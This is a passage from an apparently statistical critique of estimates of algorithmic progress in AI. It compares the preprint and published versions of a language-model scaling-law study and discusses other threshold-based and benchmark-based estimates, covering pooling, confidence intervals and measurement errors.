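Lᵢ is the actual loss of language model i, and L̂₍ᵢ₎ is the prediction from the fit that left it out. With nearly 200 language models, the comparison takes about 17,000 fits. The comparison discourages needless flexibility, because a coefficient that only fits noise in the other records worsens the prediction for the omitted record. For example, structure 11 has 18 coefficients, and in the published version its test error is 0.144 without a penalty but about 0.045 with one.

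The table gives the lowest test error that each structure achieved with any of the six penalties.

| Structure | What distinguishes it | Preprint | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same coefficients for all benchmarks | 0.0523 | 0.0476 |
| 2 | As 1, without progress in the parameter term | 0.0537 | 0.0505 |
| 3 | As 1, without progress in the data term | 0.0522 | 0.0473 |
| 4 | As 1, with α_year separate for each benchmark | 0.0511 | 0.0462 |
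| 5 | As 1, with β_year separate for each benchmark | 0.0500 | 0.0446 |
| 6 | As 1, with both yearly coefficients separate | 0.0502 | 0.0452 |
| 7 | As 1, with constants a and b separate for each benchmark | 0.0486 | 0.0468 |
| 8 | As 7, without progress in the parameter term | 0.0487 | 0.0467 |
| 9 | As 7, without progress in the data term | 0.0493 | 0.0461 |
| 10 | As 7, with both yearly coefficients separate | 0.0485 | 0.0422 |
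| 11 | As 10, with scaling exponents separate too | 0.0510 | 0.0440 |
| 12 | As 7, with one yearly coefficient for both terms | 0.0490 | 0.0457 |
| 13 | As 7, with different exponents for transformers | 0.0501 | 0.0438 |
| 14 | As 7, with progress only through changing exponents | 0.0630 | 0.0514 |
| 15 | As 7, with changing exponents as well | 0.0486 | 0.0461 |

### Why structure 7 was the preferred law

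Structure 10 has the lowest error in both versions, but Ho and colleagues preferred structure 7. They argue that structure 7 predicts essentially as well, has fewer coefficients, and gives a single rate of progress instead of one for each benchmark. They count two fewer coefficients in structure 7, but by their formulas the difference is four, with 10 in structure 7 and 14 in structure 10.

In the preprint, the two errors were 0.04856 and 0.04848, a difference of 0.2%. After corrections to the data, structure 7 has an error of 0.0484 at its stated penalty, compared with 0.0422 for structure 10. Even with its best penalty, structure 7 ranks eleventh of the 15. A chart in the same paper that sorts the structures by test error puts it fifth, so the chart and the table of errors probably come from different runs. Of structures 13 to 15, structure 7 outperforms only structure 14 in the table,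 though the published text still states that it outperforms all three.

The gap remains small in practice. The square roots of the two test errors are 0.22 and 0.21, so a typical prediction of perplexity is off by about 25% with structure 7 and 23% with structure 10. If the prediction errors were independent and normal, each test error would have a standard error of about 0.005, nearly as large as the gap of 0.006. The comparison is more precise than these standard errors suggest because both structures predict the same language models, but calculating its precision requires the individual prediction errors.

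Test error is also a poor guide to the halving time. Ho and colleagues fitted a law with no algorithmic progress and got a test error of 0.063. This law explains about 88% of the variation in loss, compared with 91% for the preferred law. Most of the fit comes from size, data and benchmark, so two laws can predict losses almost equally well but disagree greatly about the effect of time. For example, structures 8 and 9 both predict slightly better than structure 7 in the published version, although one puts all the progress in the data term and the other puts it all in the parameter term.

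Leaving out one language model at a time also makes the test too easy. When the analyst removes one OPT model, others from the same paper can stay in the dataset, and the errors they share with it help predict its loss. Removing whole papers would better test how well a law predicts results from a new paper, and might change the ranking.

Ho and colleagues conclude from structure 14 that changes in the scaling exponents contributed very little to progress. In this structure, the exponent for parameters is α_param + α_rate × ln Y, and the exponent for data has the same form. If Y is the calendar year, as their definitions imply, ln Y rises only from 7.607 in 2012 to 7.612 in 2023. For the exponent to rise by 0.01 over that period, α_rate would have to be about 1.8, and α_param would have to be about −14 to compensate. Even the weakest nonzero penalty would then add about 0.016 to the quantity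 that the fit minimizes. The structure could not gain that much, because even without a penalty its test error is 0.051, only 0.013 below that of the law with no progress. With any of the five nonzero penalties, its error is 0.063 to 0.064, about the same as with no progress. The penalty may therefore have prevented the exponents from changing, so the result is weak evidence that they were constant.

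### Pooling the estimates

To include the disagreement between structures, Ho and colleagues combined the bootstrap halving times from several specifications into one long list and took the percentiles of that list. If F_k(t) is the share of halving times below t for specification k, and the K specifications contribute equally, the pooled share is:

F(t) = (1/K) × Σ F_k(t)

The preprint pooled the ten pairs of structure and penalty with the lowest test errors. Those errors were nearly indistinguishable, ranging from 0.0485 to 0.0492, and the pairs came from only five structures (7, 8, 10, 12 and 15). Structure 10 appeared three times with different penalties. The pool therefore contained several near-copies, while the other ten structures had no influence on it. The pooled median was 7.8 months, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

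The published version uses each structure once, with its best penalty, and leaves out structure 14. The aim was to better represent the uncertainty between structures, and the change does remove near-copies that differ only in penalty. The pooled median is 7.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months.

On a logarithmic scale, this interval is 2.1 times as wide as the 90% interval for structure 7. The variance of a pooled distribution is the average variance within the structures plus the variance between their means. If every structure were as precise as structure 7 and the distributions were roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, differences between structures would account for about three-quarters of the pooled variance. The actual share is probably lower, because structures with separate rates for each benchmark should give noisier estimates. Even so, an interval this wide is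 hard to reconcile with the remark in the paper's discussion that a wide range of structures give consistent estimates.

### How the headline changed

The next table compares the two versions. All halving times are in months.

| | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred law, median | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| Preferred law, 90% interval | not given | 3.3 to 11.3 |
| Preferred law, 95% interval | 4.5 to 14.3 | 2.4 to 14.8 |
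| Pooled median | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| Pooled 90% interval | not given | 1.7 to 22.5 |
| Pooled 95% interval | 1.5 to 17.6 | 0.9 to 24.6 |
| Halving time in the abstract | about 8 | about 8 |
| Interval in the abstract | 5 to 14 (95%) | 2 to 22 (90%) |
| Basis of that interval | preferred law | pool |
| Halving time in the conclusions | 8 to 9 | 7 to 8 |

The abstract's central estimate stayed at 8 months only because its basis changed. With the corrected data, the preferred law's median fell from 8.4 to 6.1 months, which raises the annual factor from 2.7 to 3.9. Compounded over nine years, the pooled 7.5 months gives the published figure of about 22,000 times less compute, while 6.1 months would give about 210,000 times less.

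Ho and colleagues say in an appendix that they rechecked the data, fixed errors, and changed how they pooled the estimates. They add that the resulting changes were well within the uncertainty they had already reported. This is true of the preferred law's median, but it is only mildly reassuring, because correcting errors in a sample should ideally change the estimate much less than drawing a new sample would.

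Correcting the data and switching from the preferred law to the pool both widened the interval. At the 95% level, the slow end of the preferred law's interval was 3.2 times the fast end in the preprint. The corrected data raised that ratio to 6.2, and switching to the pool raised it to 27. On a logarithmic scale, the correction widened the interval by 57%, and the switch widened it by another 82%. The published abstract reported a 90% interval, which made the range look narrower. At the preprint's confidence level, it would have given about 1 to 25 months. The low end, a halving time of 0.9 months before rounding, means an annual factor of about 10,000.

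Ho and colleagues call the range from 1.7 to 22.5 months a 95% interval in their main text but a 90% interval in the abstract and an appendix. The 90% label must be correct, because a footnote comparing the same pool with the preprint's 95% intervals gives a wider range of 0.9 to 24.6 months.

### Which version later work uses

Both intervals are still in circulation. The proceedings abstract gives 2 to 22 months, but Ho and colleagues' summary on Epoch AI's website still gives 5 to 14. One copy of the conference's poster page has the old interval and another has the new one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites "a 2024 study" for an improvement of roughly 2 to 6 times a year. That range is close to the preprint's 1.8 to 5.3 times a year and far narrower than the published interval of about 1.4 to 130.

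Other papers use only the central estimate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates progress from the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, finds a factor of about 3.5 per year, and describes this as a close match to the 2024 study. That factor lies between the published estimates of 3.0 (pooled) and 3.9 (preferred law), but a factor of 50 per year would also fall within the published interval. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which uses capability scores, likewise compares its much higher rate with the central estimates.

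*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a rate of about threefold a year to illustrate how monitoring requirements could change. If a training run needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022, the same result would take about 1,000 in 2024. The 2024 figure would range from about 360 to 3,000 chips with the preprint's interval, and from two or three chips to about 4,700 with the published one.

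### Three definitions of training data

In all the pooled structures, D, the amount of training data, is the number of tokens in the dataset. Ho and colleagues also tried the number of tokens processed during training, which counts a token again on each pass through the data. Some papers report 100 to 1,000 passes. A model trained for 100 passes through 100 million tokens would have a D of 100 million under the first definition and 10 billion under the second. Their third definition gives less weight to repeated tokens, because in earlier experiments the benefit of repetition dropped considerably after about four passes.

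The number of passes is unknown for around 100 language models. Ho and colleagues either dropped these models or assumed a single pass. The table gives the median halving time in months for the preferred law, with the 95% interval in brackets.

| Definition of D | Unknown number of passes | Preprint | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset size | not needed | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (2.6 to 14.8) |
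| Tokens seen | models dropped | 3.5 (1.4 to 20.9) | 3.0 (0.9 to 22.0) |
| Tokens seen | one pass assumed | 9.1 (4.8 to 16.9) | 1.7 (−7.3 to 20.2) |
| Tokens seen, with diminishing returns | models dropped | 5.7 (1.7 to 28.0) | 3.4 (0.9 to 10.9) |
| Tokens seen, with diminishing returns | one pass assumed | 9.2 (4.8 to 18.1) | 5.8 (2.4 to 16.4) |

The published median halving times range from 1.7 to 6.1 months, or annual factors from about 130 down to 4. As with any interval taken from a sorted list that includes negative halving times, the endpoints of the interval from −7.3 to 20.2 months are not limits on the rate. Ho and colleagues correctly interpret this interval as showing no significant progress, and suspect that assuming a single pass is a poor choice under this definition.

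This variant also changed far more between versions than the headline estimate did. Its median fell from 9.1 months in the preprint to 1.7 months in the published version, well below the preprint's interval of 4.8 to 16.9 months. Ho and colleagues concluded in the preprint that their results were robust to the definition of training data. In the published version, they more accurately describe the estimates as overlapping but highly noisy.

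Dropping the models with an unknown number of passes removes more than 40% of the records, so the shorter halving times in those rows may come from the smaller sample rather than the definition. A fit using the dataset-size definition on the reduced sample would separate the two effects, but neither version includes one.

D is hard to define because in the formula 6ND it must count every token processed, while in the scaling law it must measure how much a model can learn from its data, so diminishing returns make sense there. No single definition meets both requirements for a model that made hundreds of passes over its data. Ho and colleagues chose dataset size for simplicity, and cross-validation gives little reason to prefer it. A version of structure 7 that accounts for repeated passes has a lowest test error of 0.0456, slightly better than the original's 0.0468.

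Other changes to the data or formula made less difference. Adding a term for vocabulary size gave a median of 5.5 months and a 90% interval of 2.6 to 11.8. Using only language models trained on a benchmark's training text but not its test text gave 5.7 months, with an interval of 1.7 to 12.6.

### The rejected compute-only law

Ho and colleagues also tried a law with a single term for total compute, which would make the halving time simpler to calculate:

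L = exp[a − α_year (Y − Y₀) − α_compute ln(C / C₀)]

Here the halving time is ln 2 × α_compute / α_year. Ho and colleagues report halving times of about 1 to 5 months and an α_compute of only 0.004, with a 95% interval of 0.002 to 0.012. With that exponent, doubling a model's compute would lower its loss by less than 0.3%. The law therefore attributes almost all the improvement to the passage of time.

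They left this law out of the pool for good reasons. It doesn't account for the balance between size and data, and it has the wrong shape if size and data matter separately. They also state that it predicts far worse than any other law they considered, but that was true only in the preprint, where the fit apparently failed. In the published version, its test error of 0.055 is higher than the best result for every candidate structure but lower than the error of either law without algorithmic progress. The reported exponent and its interval are identical in both versions, so they may come from the failed fit.

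Analysts might reject a law because its form is unrealistic or because its halving time is implausible. If they remove laws for giving surprising answers, the pooled range partly reflects what they expected before seeing the data. Here the objections to the law's form are enough to reject it, but the published version still needs a new estimate of what the law implies.

### What a pooled range means

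Taking the middle 90% of a pooled list doesn't guarantee 90% coverage, even if every bootstrap works perfectly. Suppose a pool has 14 equally weighted structures, only one of which is correct, and the other 13 all give much faster progress. The correct structure supplies 7.1% of the list. Cutting off the slowest 5% of the list removes 70% of the correct structure's halving times, so the slow end of the pooled interval is at the 30th percentile of those halving times. If the correct structure's estimates are normally distributed around the truth, the pooled interval would contain the true value only about 30% of the time.

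Pooling can also make an interval too wide. If the correct structure gives an estimate near the middle and the others give estimates that are too high or too low on either side, the interval will contain the true value nearly every time. The actual coverage depends on which structures the analyst includes and how their errors compare.

Equal weights are a strong assumption because the structures overlap. Structure 8 is structure 7 with one coefficient fixed at zero, and structures 4 to 6 are variations on structure 1. Adding three more variations on structure 1 would move the pooled percentiles without adding evidence. Equal weighting also gives structure 2 as much influence as structure 10, although its test error is higher (0.0505 versus 0.0422).

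The structures don't all estimate the same quantity. Structure 10 gives a separate rate for each benchmark, and structure 13 gives different rates for transformers and other designs. In structure 15, the exponents change over time, so the halving time depends on the date. Part of the pooled spread could therefore be real variation in the rate rather than uncertainty about a single average.

None of the 15 structures lets the yearly coefficients change partway through the period. Ho and colleagues tested for such a change by letting the rate in structure 7 change once, trying the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 as the cutoff. The median halving time was shorter after every cutoff, but only slightly except in 2017, when it was much shorter. They see no strong evidence of a drastic speedup, but acknowledge that the test has little power to detect a smaller one.

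### Weighted averaging and inference after selection

Model averaging can replace equal weights with weights that depend on how well each structure predicts. A common method, Akaike weighting, can be adapted to test errors. With n independent observations and normal errors, the weight of structure k is:

w_k = CV_k^(−n/2) / Σ_j CV_j^(−n/2)

With n = 190 and the preprint's lowest errors, structure 10 gets 25% of the weight, structure 7 gets 21% and structure 15 gets 19%. With the published errors, structure 10 gets 95% and structure 7 gets less than 0.01%. The formula raises the ratio of the errors to the 95th power, which greatly magnifies a 10% difference. Related models from the same papers reduce the effective number of observations, but even with n = 100, structure 10 would get 70%.

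Weighting the structures by how accurately they predict loss would make the pool less arbitrary, but would probably make it overconfident. Accuracy in predicting loss is weak evidence about the halving time, and a second round of data corrections could change the weights completely. Bayesian model averaging instead weights each structure by its probability given the data. The resulting credible interval depends on the prior probabilities of the structures and on the priors for their coefficients.

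Inference after selection covers a different case, in which an analyst uses the data to choose a structure and then calculates the interval as though that choice had been fixed in advance. The interval leaves out the possibility that another sample would have led to another choice. The preferred law's intervals have this fault in both versions.

One remedy is to repeat the selection inside the bootstrap. For each resample, the analyst compares all 90 specifications, selects one and records only its halving time. Structures that are selected often then contribute more to the interval. Copies of the same language model must stay together during cross-validation, or the analyst would be testing a fit on data used to estimate it. With tenfold cross-validation, which leaves out a tenth of the data at a time, 100 resamples would take 90,000 fits. The selection rule must be one a computer can apply,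 such as choosing the simplest structure within 2% of the lowest test error. In the published data, that rule would select structure 10, not structure 7.

Splitting the data is simpler. The analyst chooses a structure using half of the papers and estimates the halving time from the other half, so chance patterns in the data used for the estimate can't influence the choice. Using half as much data would make the interval about 40% wider, and because few papers date from before 2017, each half would contain very little evidence about the early years. The interval would also still assume that the chosen structure is correct. Pooling at least shows some of the disagreement between structures, so the published range is more informative than the preferred law's interval. However, the published range is better treated as a sensitivity range than as an interval with 90% coverage.

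## Estimates from models that reach the same capability

Researchers can also estimate algorithmic progress without a scaling law. They choose a level of performance, find successive models that reached it with less training compute, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of compute against date. The slope gives the halving time. This method avoids choosing among 15 structures for the scaling law, but it discards every model that isn't near the chosen level, so the line often depends on only three to seven models.

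### The 44-fold saving since AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used this method for image classifiers. When they trained AlexNet themselves, the correct label was among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test photographs, and they used this accuracy as the target. For AlexNet and 15 later designs, they counted the passes through the ImageNet photographs needed to reach the target, then multiplied by the number of images and the operations per image to get the total computation. AlexNet took 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per image, while EfficientNet-b0, a design from 2019, took 4 passes at 0.39 billion. AlexNet therefore needed about 44 times as much computation. Hernandez and Brown estimate that the computation needed to reach the target halved every 16 months.

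They don't report a confidence interval, but their results are enough to calculate one. For each year with a new record, the table lists the most efficient design.

| Design | Year, x | Saving relative to AlexNet | Halvings, y |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1 | 0 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 4.3 | 2.10 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 21 | 4.39 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 25 | 4.64 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 44 | 5.46 |

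With x̄ and ȳ for the averages, the slope of the best-fitting line is:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)² = 25.8 / 34 = 0.760 halvings a year

This is a halving time of 15.8 months. The standard error of the slope depends on how far the points scatter around the line and on how widely the dates are spread:

s² = (sum of squared residuals) / (n − 2) = 0.327 / 3, so s = 0.330

standard error = s / √Σ(x − x̄)² = 0.330 / √34 = 0.057

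With only five points, the scatter s is itself uncertain, so the interval uses a multiplier of 3.18 from the t-distribution instead of the usual 1.96. The 95% interval for the slope is then 0.58 to 0.94 halvings a year, or a halving time of 12.8 to 20.7 months.

The multiplier grows quickly as the number of points falls. The next table repeats the calculation without the earliest designs.

| Designs used | Multiplier | Halvings a year | 95% interval | Halving time |
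|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 3.18 | 0.76 | 0.58 to 0.94 | 12.8 to 20.7 months |
| Last four | 4.30 | 0.66 | 0.42 to 0.91 | 13 to 29 months |
| Last three | 12.71 | 0.53 | −1.5 to 2.6 | above 4.6 months, or negative |

The last three points lie close to a straight line, but the confidence interval for the rate estimated from them is very wide. A line through two points fits perfectly, so its error can't be estimated from the fit.

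Even the five-point interval is too optimistic. A t-interval assumes independent errors, but each later design is in the table because it used less compute than all the designs before it. This selection guarantees a positive slope, so an interval that excludes zero is not evidence of progress.

The interval also doesn't account for choices about how to train the models. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy, almost the target, after 62 of its 90 passes. Hernandez and Brown note that if its developers had stopped there, the total saving would have been 30-fold, which would lengthen the halving time in the example to about 17 months. For every design except AlexNet, they also lowered the learning rate (the size of each training step) more smoothly, which often made the measured efficiency two to four times higher. If this change raised the measured efficiency of every later design fourfold, the halving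 time without it would be about 23 months, outside the interval.

The halving time was 17 months for a harder target, the accuracy of the 2015 classifier ResNet-50. Other tasks gave much faster rates. The transformer needed 61 times less compute than a translation system from three years earlier, a halving time of 6 months. OpenAI trained its system for the video game Dota 2 a second time two months later and matched its earlier skill with a fifth of the compute, a halving time of 25 days. Hernandez and Brown caution that the Dota result came from one research group over a short period, so it isn't comparable with the rate for a whole field.

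The method also measures progress only after some model has reached the target. Nobody knows how much compute the methods of 2011 would have needed to match AlexNet, so the 44-fold saving leaves out AlexNet's own improvement over earlier methods. Hernandez and Brown therefore think their figure may greatly underestimate progress in image classification.

### How the threshold changes the answer

Erdil and Besiroglu object that the estimate depends heavily on the chosen threshold. They illustrate this with halving times for five levels of ImageNet accuracy, where only a model's first guess counts.

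| Accuracy | Halving time | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 months | 2.9 |
| 70% | 7.46 months | 3.1 |
| 80% | 6.71 months | 3.5 |
| 84% | 5.35 months | 4.7 |
| 88% | 0.67 months | about 250,000 |

Their fitted law, in which accuracy is the product of a compute part and a data part, explains the pattern. With ImageNet's usual number of images, the data part limits accuracy to 85.6% in 2012, however much compute a model uses. A 2012 model therefore needs an enormous amount of compute to reach 84% and can't reach 88% at all. A small yearly rise in the limit greatly reduces the compute needed to reach accuracies near it, but saves almost none at 60%. For 2012 to 2013, the law's coefficients give halving times of 7.6 months at 60%, 6.4 at 80% and 4.4 at 84%, close to those in the table. The coefficients are the same at every threshold, so the differences don't mean that research advanced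 faster on harder targets.

Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that Hernandez and Brown found a halving time of 16 months partly because they used a low threshold. But Erdil and Besiroglu's own table gives 7.7 months at a 60% threshold, which is roughly AlexNet's level, so the threshold can't explain most of the difference. They also suggest that modern software libraries helped the re-implemented models, which is unconvincing because faster libraries shorten training without changing the number of operations. The choice of models may matter more, since Erdil and Besiroglu exclude re-implementations and designs found by automated search, such as EfficientNet.

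For language models, Ho and colleagues made a direct check in an appendix to their preprint. They took three well-known models, found others with a similar loss, and fitted a line to the logarithm of training compute.

| Reference model | Range of losses | Halving time | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2.87 to 3.06 | 14.9 months | 1.7 |
| GPT-2 | 2.79 to 2.93 | 5.9 months | 4.1 |
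| Gopher | 1.87 to 2.32 | 6.9 months | 3.3 |

All three results are close to or within the preprint's interval of 5 to 14 months. But the ranges for Megatron-LM and GPT-2 overlap, and their halving times differ by a factor of 2.5. Progress is unlikely to differ much between such similar losses, so much of the gap is probably due to having few models. Ho and colleagues say they don't rely on this check because it depends on the reference model and because few later models have known training compute. The appendix describes the saving as 5-fold to 100-fold per year, but those must be totals over several years, because halving times of 6 to 15 months imply annual factors of about 1.7 to 4.

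The models in each range are not equally good. With the preprint's small scaling exponents, lowering the loss from 3.06 to 2.87 would take about 13 times more compute. If the later models in a range tend to have higher losses than the earlier ones, part of the apparent saving in compute comes from their worse performance. A narrower range would reduce this error but leave fewer models.

### Joining benchmarks into one capability score

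Few benchmarks are useful for long, because new models soon get nearly every question right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combines many benchmarks into one capability score, which makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. The formula is:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α_b measures how sharply scores rise with capability, and is low for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions.

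Models tested on several benchmarks link the benchmarks' scales. If two models were both tested on an easy benchmark and a hard one, their scores show how much harder the second is. A third model tested only on the hard benchmark can then go on the same scale as a fourth tested only on the easy one. The dataset has 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. It includes only models with scores on at least four benchmarks.

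The predictions would stay the same if every capability and difficulty increased by the same number, or if the scale were stretched and the slopes reduced to match. The researchers therefore fix the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1. On this scale, GPT-4 from March 2023 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 from August 2025 has 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. The most capable models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. This trend includes the effect of larger training runs, so it doesn't measure algorithmic progress alone.

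### Separating compute from algorithms

To isolate algorithmic progress, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* models capability as a function of training compute F:

C_m = k ln F_m + b_m

The coefficient k measures how much a given increase in compute raises capability, and b_m measures the quality of the model's algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

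The researchers estimate k from families of models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. This improves on the language-model records, where compute and algorithms mostly changed together. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta with four models each. Their average k is 0.168. Among the models that were most capable at release, b rose by 0.297 a year. The annual factor is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, which gives a halving time of 4.7 months.

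| Family used for k | k | Δb per year (95% interval) | Annual factor (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.48) | 5 (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 (0.05 to 0.47) | 4 (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.49) | 20 (7 to 50) |

The paper summarizes these results as a range of 1 to 50 times a year. Each interval comes from the t-distribution for the slope of b over time and treats k as exactly known, although k comes from just four models. The combined range covers three values of k, so it allows for some uncertainty about k, but it has no definite confidence level.

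A rough calculation shows how much the uncertainty about k could matter. A smaller k raises the annual factor in two ways, because it also leaves more of the improvement for algorithms to explain. The three rows closely follow the line Δb = 0.61 − 1.75k, so:

ln(annual factor) = Δb / k ≈ 0.61 / k − 1.75

If the three families were a random sample of all families, the t-distribution would give a 95% interval for the average k of 0.06 to 0.27, which corresponds to an annual factor of 1.7 to more than 2,000. Three families are too few to make this upper end reliable or to rule out values far above 50.

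The researchers tried several other ways to estimate the rate. In the first two rows below, each range runs from the lowest to the highest limit among the families' separate intervals. The other ranges are ordinary 95% intervals.

| Method | k | Annual factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three families | 0.168 | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Four families, including distilled models | 0.1625 | 5 | 2 to 40 |
| All models, ignoring date when estimating k | 0.22 | 2.7 | 1.1 to 6.5 |
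| All models, estimating k and the effect of date together | about 0.12 | 20 | 7 to 40 |

Distilled models are trained partly on a larger model's outputs. The main analysis excludes them because their training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model, but developers often don't disclose distillation.

The last two rows use similar data, yet their intervals don't overlap. Newer models usually have both more compute and better algorithms, so an estimate of k that ignores the date attributes some of the algorithms' benefit to compute, a bias the researchers acknowledge. The method that includes the date avoids this bias but has to separate the effects of compute and algorithms, which improved together. Each interval measures only the scatter within its own method.

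The results also depend on which models represent the frontier. The three families give a central estimate of 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40, when the frontier consists of the models with the highest b at each date instead of the highest capability. Selecting for high b favors models whose b is too high by chance, so part of this increase may not be real.

### Direct comparisons and a factor of 5^12

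*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also includes a direct check that doesn't require k. The researchers divide the capability scale into overlapping ranges 0.3 units wide. In each range, they select the first model with known training compute and each later model that used less compute than any before it, then fit a line if there are at least three such models. The ten ranges give annual factors of 2, 2, 3, 5, 10, 10, 20, 40, 300 and 400.

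The median is about 10, fairly close to the main estimate of 6. However, the two highest results come from the ranges 1.2 to 1.5 and 1.3 to 1.6, which mostly overlap and probably share many models, so they are more like one extreme result than two. With k at 0.168, a difference of 0.3 units also corresponds to a factor of 6 in compute, so models in the same range can differ by as much as a year of progress at the main estimate.

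A footnote in the paper gives an example of this method failing badly. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly, and used around a fifth of the training compute. Compounding that fivefold reduction over twelve months gives a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million a year. The two companies had chosen to use different amounts of compute, and their methods didn't become five times more efficient in a month. When release dates are close together, Σ(x − x̄)² in the standard error formula is small, which greatly magnifies any difference between companies or any error in the compute estimates.

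The researchers also measured how fast capability rose among models with about the same training compute. The results ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of 0.4. With k at 0.168, the median is equivalent to a factor of about 11 a year.

### MIRI's estimate of 16-fold to 60-fold a year

MIRI's 2025 analysis bases its main result on direct comparison. It measures capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and takes most of its compute estimates from Epoch AI's database. For each threshold on the index (5, 10, 15 and so on), it fits a line through the models that reached the threshold with less compute than any earlier model. The estimated rates of progress for the twelve thresholds with enough data range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year.

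The headline figure of about 60-fold is a weighted mean of the slopes on a logarithmic scale, with weights that the author chose by judgment. The median of the slopes is 16-fold. The 30,000-fold rate at the threshold of 45 comes from six models released within seven months. Without it, the weighted mean would fall from 57-fold to about 25-fold, but the median would hardly move. The median is therefore the better summary of such scattered results.

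The author's subjective 80% range of 2-fold to 200-fold is much wider than the gap between the mean and the median because it also reflects other studies and doubts about the method.

To see whether unusual models caused the high rates, the author left out each record-setting model in turn, identified the new set of records, and refitted the line. The table gives the annual factors for some thresholds.

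| Threshold | All models | Lowest after leaving one out | Highest after leaving one out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 1.2 | 10 million |
| 15 | 11 | 8 | 13 |
| 20 | 9 | 8 | 33 |
| 40 | 16 | 9 | 17,000 |
| 45 | 30,000 | 3,300 | 210,000 |

The author concluded that outliers were not the main cause, because the lowest rates were often still high. This is reasonable for single models, but the test can't detect two unusual models that have the same effect. The test also shows that one model can change a slope by several orders of magnitude, so the slopes for individual thresholds mean little.

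One critic argued that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 drove the results, because their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with less compute without any unusual progress. The author excluded both models, which lowered the weighted mean from 57-fold to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong, but pointed out that the fall in the mean is large for the removal of two models.

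The critic also thought the method was unreliable because its results varied so widely. When the author included the least certain compute estimates, one threshold gave a rate above 10^16 a year. The author agreed that no single number deserved much confidence, but said most of the results were still well above the threefold rate from earlier work. Their forecasts for the following year were similar. The author expected a 20-fold fall in the compute needed to reach one level of the index, and the critic expected a fall of about 13-fold.

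The 16-fold rate is higher than the threefold rate partly because the analysis measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly other developers can cheaply reproduce a capability that someone has already reached. Later developers can train on the first model's outputs, and they know that the goal is achievable. The analysis also includes gains from post-training, while the 2024 study of language models does not. A 16-fold catch-up rate is therefore compatible with slower progress in the methods used for the most capable models.

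### Errors in training compute

Developers of many recent models don't publish how much compute they used for training, so analysts estimate it from the model's size and data or from the hardware used. If the errors in these estimates are random and unrelated to release date, they only add scatter to a regression of the logarithm of compute on date that includes every model at a given capability. This widens the confidence interval for the slope but doesn't bias the slope.

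Using only the record-setting models creates a bias, because a model whose compute is underestimated is more likely to set a record. Suppose there is no progress, so every model needs the same compute, but the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The first model's estimate is right on average. By the time ten models are available, the lowest estimate is on average about 5.4 times too low. If the ten models came out over a year, an analyst would wrongly infer roughly fivefold progress that year. Early versions of MIRI's analysis had this problem. They gave rates of around 200-fold because the database had incorrect compute estimates for a few models, which the author then corrected.

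Errors in compute have another effect when compute is the explanatory variable, as it is in estimating k. Random errors spread the models out along the compute axis and flatten the fitted line. If V is the variance of the true values of ln F and E the variance of the errors, the expected estimate of k is:

k × V / (V + E)

For example, if the true k is 0.168, true compute typically varies by a factor of about 7 (V = 4), and errors are a factor of 2 (E = 0.48), the estimate of k falls to 0.150. In the approximate formula above, that would raise the annual factor from about 6.6 to 10. Adding models narrows the interval around the wrong value but doesn't remove the bias. The effect should be small within the LLaMA families, because Meta published the models' sizes and amounts of training data. It may be much larger in regressions that use all models.

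Errors that change over time bias every version of the method. Most compute estimates leave out later training phases and the compute used to generate synthetic data. If the omitted share grew from negligible to half of the total over two years, the final estimates would be too low by a factor of two, which would inflate apparent progress by a factor of 1.4 a year. If the share stayed constant, every estimate would be wrong by the same factor and the slope would not change.

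### Errors in capability scores

A random error in a capability score has little effect when the score is the outcome in a regression on all models, because it adds scatter without bias. Errors do more harm when the score decides whether a model passes a threshold. A small model trained with little compute can pass and set a record because its score is too high by chance, which makes progress look too fast. With k at 0.168, an error of 0.1 units in the score equals a factor of 1.8 in compute.

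The units of the scale don't affect estimates that use k, because stretching all the scores by 10% would raise both Δb and k by 10% and leave their ratio the same. Distorting only part of the scale does affect these estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that the difficulties of the newest benchmarks are probably overestimated, because few models do well on them yet. This could stretch the top of the scale, where the newest models are.

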